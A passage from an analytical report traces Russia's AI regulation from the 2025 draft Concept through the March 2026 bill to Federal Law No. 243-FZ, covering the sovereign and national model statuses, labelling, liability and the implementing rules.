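According to www1.ru, experts were still discussing the draft in August 2025, and interdepartmental approval was to follow. No approval, revision or withdrawal has come to light since then. The ministry has not necessarily dropped the draft, because interdepartmental approval can take a long time without making news.

A March 2026 article by Pashchenko offers weak evidence that the Government had not approved the draft by then. He listed the steps that had led to an AI law, including the AI Alliance's code of ethics and the Bank of Russia's code of July 2025, but did not mention the draft. An approved concept would have belonged on that list, but he also left out the 2020 Concept, which the Government did approve.

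In January 2026 President Putin told the Government to approve, by 1 June, a national plan for introducing AI. In late November the trade news site Sostav still described that plan as a draft. On 26 November Putin proposed renewing the National Strategy to run until 2036, the news site Life.ru reported. The draft Concept runs until 2030, as does the present Strategy. If the President signs a new Strategy, the ministry will probably have to rework the draft Concept, if it is still under consideration.

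### The ministry's bill of March 2026

Seven months after proposing principles but no specific laws, the ministry published a bill to regulate nearly the whole field of AI, "On the Foundations of State Regulation of the Fields of Application of AI Technologies". The consultation ran from 18 March to 15 April 2026. In a summary of 20 March, the law firm KKMP called the bill Russia's first framework law to set up a single system of rules for the use of AI. The bill excluded defence, state security, law enforcement and emergency prevention, and was to take effect on 1 September 2027.

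The ministry divided the duties among four roles:

- Developers had to make their models secure and work out the potential risks.
- Operators, who run an AI system, had to test whether people could misuse it, explain its limits, log incidents, and stop it at once if it threatened life, health, property, the environment or state security.
- Service owners, who give users access through an app or website, had to tell them they were dealing with AI unless this was obvious, and limit the creation of illegal content.
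- Users had to follow the service's rules and not try to get around its safeguards.

Operators had the longest list of duties. *Draft Law on AI Technology Regulation* (Soloviova, 2026) defines an operator as a citizen or legal entity that runs an AI system, which could easily include a hospital with a diagnostic program. The hospital would have had to test the system for misuse, although it knew much less about the model than the developer.

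A company would have had to tell citizens when its AI made an autonomous decision affecting their rights. In cases chosen by the Government, citizens would have been able to refuse AI and get the service another way. They would also have been able to appeal against a state body's AI-assisted decision without first going to court.

State bodies would have been allowed to use only "trusted" models in their information systems and in important critical infrastructure. To get a model onto the register, a developer would have needed confirmation that the model met the security requirements of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, and of the Federal Service for Technical and Export Control. The ministry in charge of the sector, or the Bank of Russia in finance, would have set the quality requirements.

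Service owners had to label AI-generated material with two warnings, one for people and one for software. News aggregators and similar platforms with more than 100,000 daily Russian users had to check for the warning, and either add a missing one or delete the material. The ministry evidently knew that such checks are unreliable, because platforms also had to tell users that they identify synthetic content only with some probability. A contract could waive the warning for people. This was a large loophole, because a service and its client could have agreed to publish a realistic fake that only software would recognise.

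KKMP explains that everyone in the chain would have been liable for illegal results in proportion to their fault. Developers, operators and service owners would have been liable if they knew or should have known that such a result was possible, unless they had obeyed the law and could prove they had taken "exhaustive" measures to prevent it. This is a harsh test for a general-purpose model, because almost any misuse is foreseeable and few safeguards could be called exhaustive. Much would have depended on how literally courts read these two conditions.

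An operator who had compensated a victim could recover the money from the developer only by proving that a defect present at handover had caused all of the harm and that a careful operator could not have found it. A hospital that had paid a patient for a missed tumour would have struggled to prove this if its own doctors had also looked at the scan.

### Criticism and rewriting

The Presidential Council for the Codification and Enhancement of Civil Legislation objected that parts of the bill contradicted the Civil Code and undermined the foundations of copyright, according to Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The council was probably referring to a clause that protected original works whether a person or an automated system had created them. Copyright law is based on authorship, and the clause would have extended protection to works without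 an author.

Companies had more practical complaints, mainly about higher costs and restricted access, as Meduza reported.

Besides the missing risk levels, Pashchenko objected that the ministry had left security requirements and methods of control to later regulations, and had created separate "sovereign" and "national" models without explaining how they differed. He also observed that other federal bodies would have needed the ministry's agreement for their own regulations on AI. Under the sector-by-sector approach, health and transport officials could still have written rules for their sectors, but the ministry could have blocked them.

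The first changes made the bill stricter. According to www1.ru (2026), a new version in May made owners and operators responsible for information security and let the Government require sovereign or national models in banking with the central bank's agreement.

In June the Government changed direction and sent parliament a bill of only 13 articles, down from at least 19 in the March text, and renamed it "On Supporting the Development of AI Technologies". The bill no longer included the trusted models, the liability rules, the clause on works created by AI, or a ban on cross-border AI. Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Digital Development opened consultation on draft Law* lists the bill as under deliberation on 25 June.

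Denuo attributes these cuts to the council's criticism. That explanation is convincing for liability and copyright, which belong to civil law, but less so for trusted models and cross-border AI. Business objections seem a more likely reason there, though no source describes how the Government made its choices.

The State Duma then passed the bill in all three readings within two days, according to the IT news site CNews, and held the final vote on 8 July. The Federation Council approved it on 17 July, and it became Federal Law No. 243-FZ on 26 July. The public had had four weeks to comment on an earlier text in the spring, but the bill no longer contained the most disputed parts of that text. No source mentions a second consultation before the vote.

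### What Federal Law No. 243-FZ does

The law applies only to large foundation models. According to Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026), a model qualifies only if it has at least one billion parameters, suits many different tasks, and allows developers to build other software on it. The law does not cover recommendation systems, computer vision or other narrow tools. Gaidar Institute's *Kirill Chernovol commented on the adoption of the AI law in Russia* (2026) cites an estimate by the market research firm IDC that large foundation models make up about 17% of the world AI market.

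Most of the law concerns the sovereign and national statuses, which now have different definitions. For both, the developer must be a Russian-controlled company, in which the state or Russian citizens without a second nationality hold more than half of the votes. Denuo points out that this allows joint ventures with a foreign minority partner. The developer must also process requests and store data in Russian-owned data centres in Russia.

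A sovereign model must be Russian throughout, and its developer must control every stage of development and be able to reproduce it, including the training. A national model may contain foreign components under an open-source licence, so a company can start from a Chinese model such as Qwen or DeepSeek. This is a concession to industry, because the March bill had required Russian training data and Russian development at every stage for both kinds of model, which would have made it hard to build on a foreign one.

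The status brings state support and easier access to data. It also lets a developer train on copyrighted works without the owner's consent, if the developer has a lawful copy or the work is publicly available without a technical barrier such as a paywall. Denuo assumes that developers will not have to pay for this. The exception does not cover personal data. It also does not cover models without the status, so a Russian company that trains one has a strong reason to apply.

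In return, the developer must secure the model, set rules for its operation and keep technical documentation. Pepeliaev Group notes that these duties apply only to developers of sovereign and national models. The developer of a foreign chatbot with millions of Russian users therefore has fewer duties than a small Russian firm with national status. Rules meant to protect the public would put more duties on the developer of the widely used chatbot, so these duties make more sense as conditions for state support.

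Both kinds of model must also comply with Russian law and with "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". According to Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026), Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko said the Government wanted to give Russian AI "its own color" and to encourage its use in critically important fields. Parliament left the Government to set the procedure for checking models against these values.

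Labelling became optional. Providers of large foundation models must make it possible to add a warning to audio, video or images, and social platforms with more than 500,000 daily Russian users must let people add one when they post. People who make fakes to deceive others will not add a warning, though honest users may well do so.

The general provisions took effect on 1 September 2026. The rules on statuses, training data and labelling follow on 1 March 2027. The law makes companies liable for breaking it, but sl.legal's *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026) notes that the authorities had not yet introduced specific penalties.

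The third date, 1 September 2032, matters most to users of foreign models. If the Government reserves a sector for sovereign and national models, a company there may keep using any other model until that date, as long as it was already using the model on 1 March 2027 and the data stays in Russia. For example, if the Government chose medicine, a hospital already using a foreign diagnostic model on 1 March 2027 would have more than five years to replace it, but a hospital that bought the same model in April 2027 would not qualify for this transition period.

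### The implementing rules

Much of the law's effect depends on regulations that the Government had not adopted by late November 2026. In early August, officials and technology companies discussed these regulations at ANO Digital Economy. According to the state newspaper *Rossiyskaya Gazeta*, they considered attaching a status to one version of a model, with a simpler check for later versions. They also agreed to consider letting several accredited organisations do the values check. Chulpan Gossamova, who heads ANO Digital Economy, warned that badly designed rules could overburden business.

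The ministry also wanted a larger role for itself. A draft government resolution would make it the main AI regulator, sl.legal reported on 3 August. Later that month, CNews' *Россиян спасут от опасного ИИ Ozon и Wildberries* (2026) reported on a draft resolution with a similar aim and put the cost at 3 billion, presumably roubles.

On 27 November the ministry published a package of draft rules it had prepared with the IT industry. According to Sostav, a developer seeking a status for its model first has the Institute for System Programming of the Russian Academy of Sciences examine it, then applies to the ministry. The ministry checks the documents and asks the security agencies for their agreement. A government commission on digital development makes the final decision, and the ministry enters the model in a public register.

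The business daily Kommersant reports that the institute's examination covers traditional values as well as the law. A software institute can test how a model answers a set of questions, but it needs criteria to judge whether the answers fit traditional values, and the published accounts of the package give none. They also name only one institute, although the August talks had considered several organisations, and do not mention the simpler check for new versions. If every update has to go through all the steps, the version with the status could often be an old one.

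The ministry also proposed letting developers train sovereign and national models on state data, except personal data and legally protected secrets, and request datasets that the state catalogues do not yet contain. The developer of a national model would have to control its essential characteristics and be free to retrain it, even if this changes what the model does. That seems a sensible test of independence, because it depends on what the company can do with a foreign model rather than where the model came from.

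An expert told the radio station Business FM that the rules could slow down Russian models because companies would face many bureaucratic obstacles. CNews had already observed in August that many AI companies would be unable to get national status. The expert's objection is plausible, given how many bodies have to agree. It is weaker while the status is voluntary, because a company can avoid the procedure by giving up the benefits. Once the Government closes a sector to other models, a delay at the institute or the security agencies will keep a developer out of that market.

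### How the draft compares with the bill and the law

The table compares the reported contents of the draft with the two later texts. Lawyers' summaries of the July law describe its aims and rules but do not list all its principles, so the last column mostly covers rules.

| Point | Draft, August 2025 | Bill, March 2026 | Law, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-centred approach | Principle | Principle that human rights come first, with rights to notice, appeal and compensation | Safety of individuals among the aims, with few reported rights for them |
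| Trust in technology | Principle | Register of "trusted" models | Register dropped |
| Technological sovereignty | Principle | An aim, and a principle under the name "technological independence" | An aim, with two statuses for Russian models |
| Autonomy and free will | Principle | Principle in the same words, with a right to refuse AI in some cases | No such right reported |
| Ban on harm | Principle | Principle of safety, a duty to stop dangerous systems, and liability rules | Security duties for models with a status, and no rules on liability for harm |
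| Preventing anthropomorphisation | Principle | Not a principle, but a duty to tell users they are dealing with AI | Nothing reported |
| Risk-based rules | Not mentioned in press reports | Principle without risk levels | Principle without risk levels |
| Comprehensive AI law | No specific laws proposed | Framework for nearly all uses of AI | Large foundation models only |

The March bill's principles are close to the draft's, though the bill also had some that press reports on the draft do not mention, such as traditional values and favourable conditions for developing AI. The same ministry was behind both, so it may well have reused some of its work, but it could also have taken the principles of autonomy and sovereignty from older documents. No source says that the draft led to any provision of the bill or the law.

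Technological sovereignty is the principle that survived the rewriting best, and it has the most detailed rules in the final law. The protections for individuals mostly disappeared. The March bill would have required a bank to tell loan applicants if it let a program reject them on its own. The July law has no reported equivalent, and a typical scoring program is too specialised to fall under it anyway.

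The law's provisions on risk are weaker than the principle it states. Gaidar Institute researcher Chernovol notes that it sets neither degrees of risk nor general rules for assessing them. Instead, the law separates models by size and by who controls them. It therefore covers a large model that writes birthday greetings but not a small one that helps steer a truck, even though the truck could kill someone. The Government could still consider risk when it chooses the sectors for sovereign and national models, and Interfax mentions "sensitive" areas such as state information systems. But the restriction in those sectors depends on a model's status, so a foreign model would be excluded even if it were safe.

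sl.legal calls the July law "not comprehensive", which makes it a better fit for the draft than the March bill was. A narrow statute with details in government regulations, alongside existing sector laws, standards and ethics codes, is compatible with the hybrid approach that Neznamov and colleagues attribute to the draft. The fit may be accidental, though. The ministry itself proposed a broad framework only seven months after the draft, and the known objections to that framework were about the Civil Code, costs and vague wording. Nobody is on record as saying that it contradicted the draft.

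The July law also fits the hybrid approach only partly, because it covers one type of technology in every sector, whereas the hybrid approach works sector by sector. A bank and a hospital using the same large model come under the same statute. They will face different rules only if the Government closes one of their sectors to models without a status, or if the authorities that already supervise them add their own rules.
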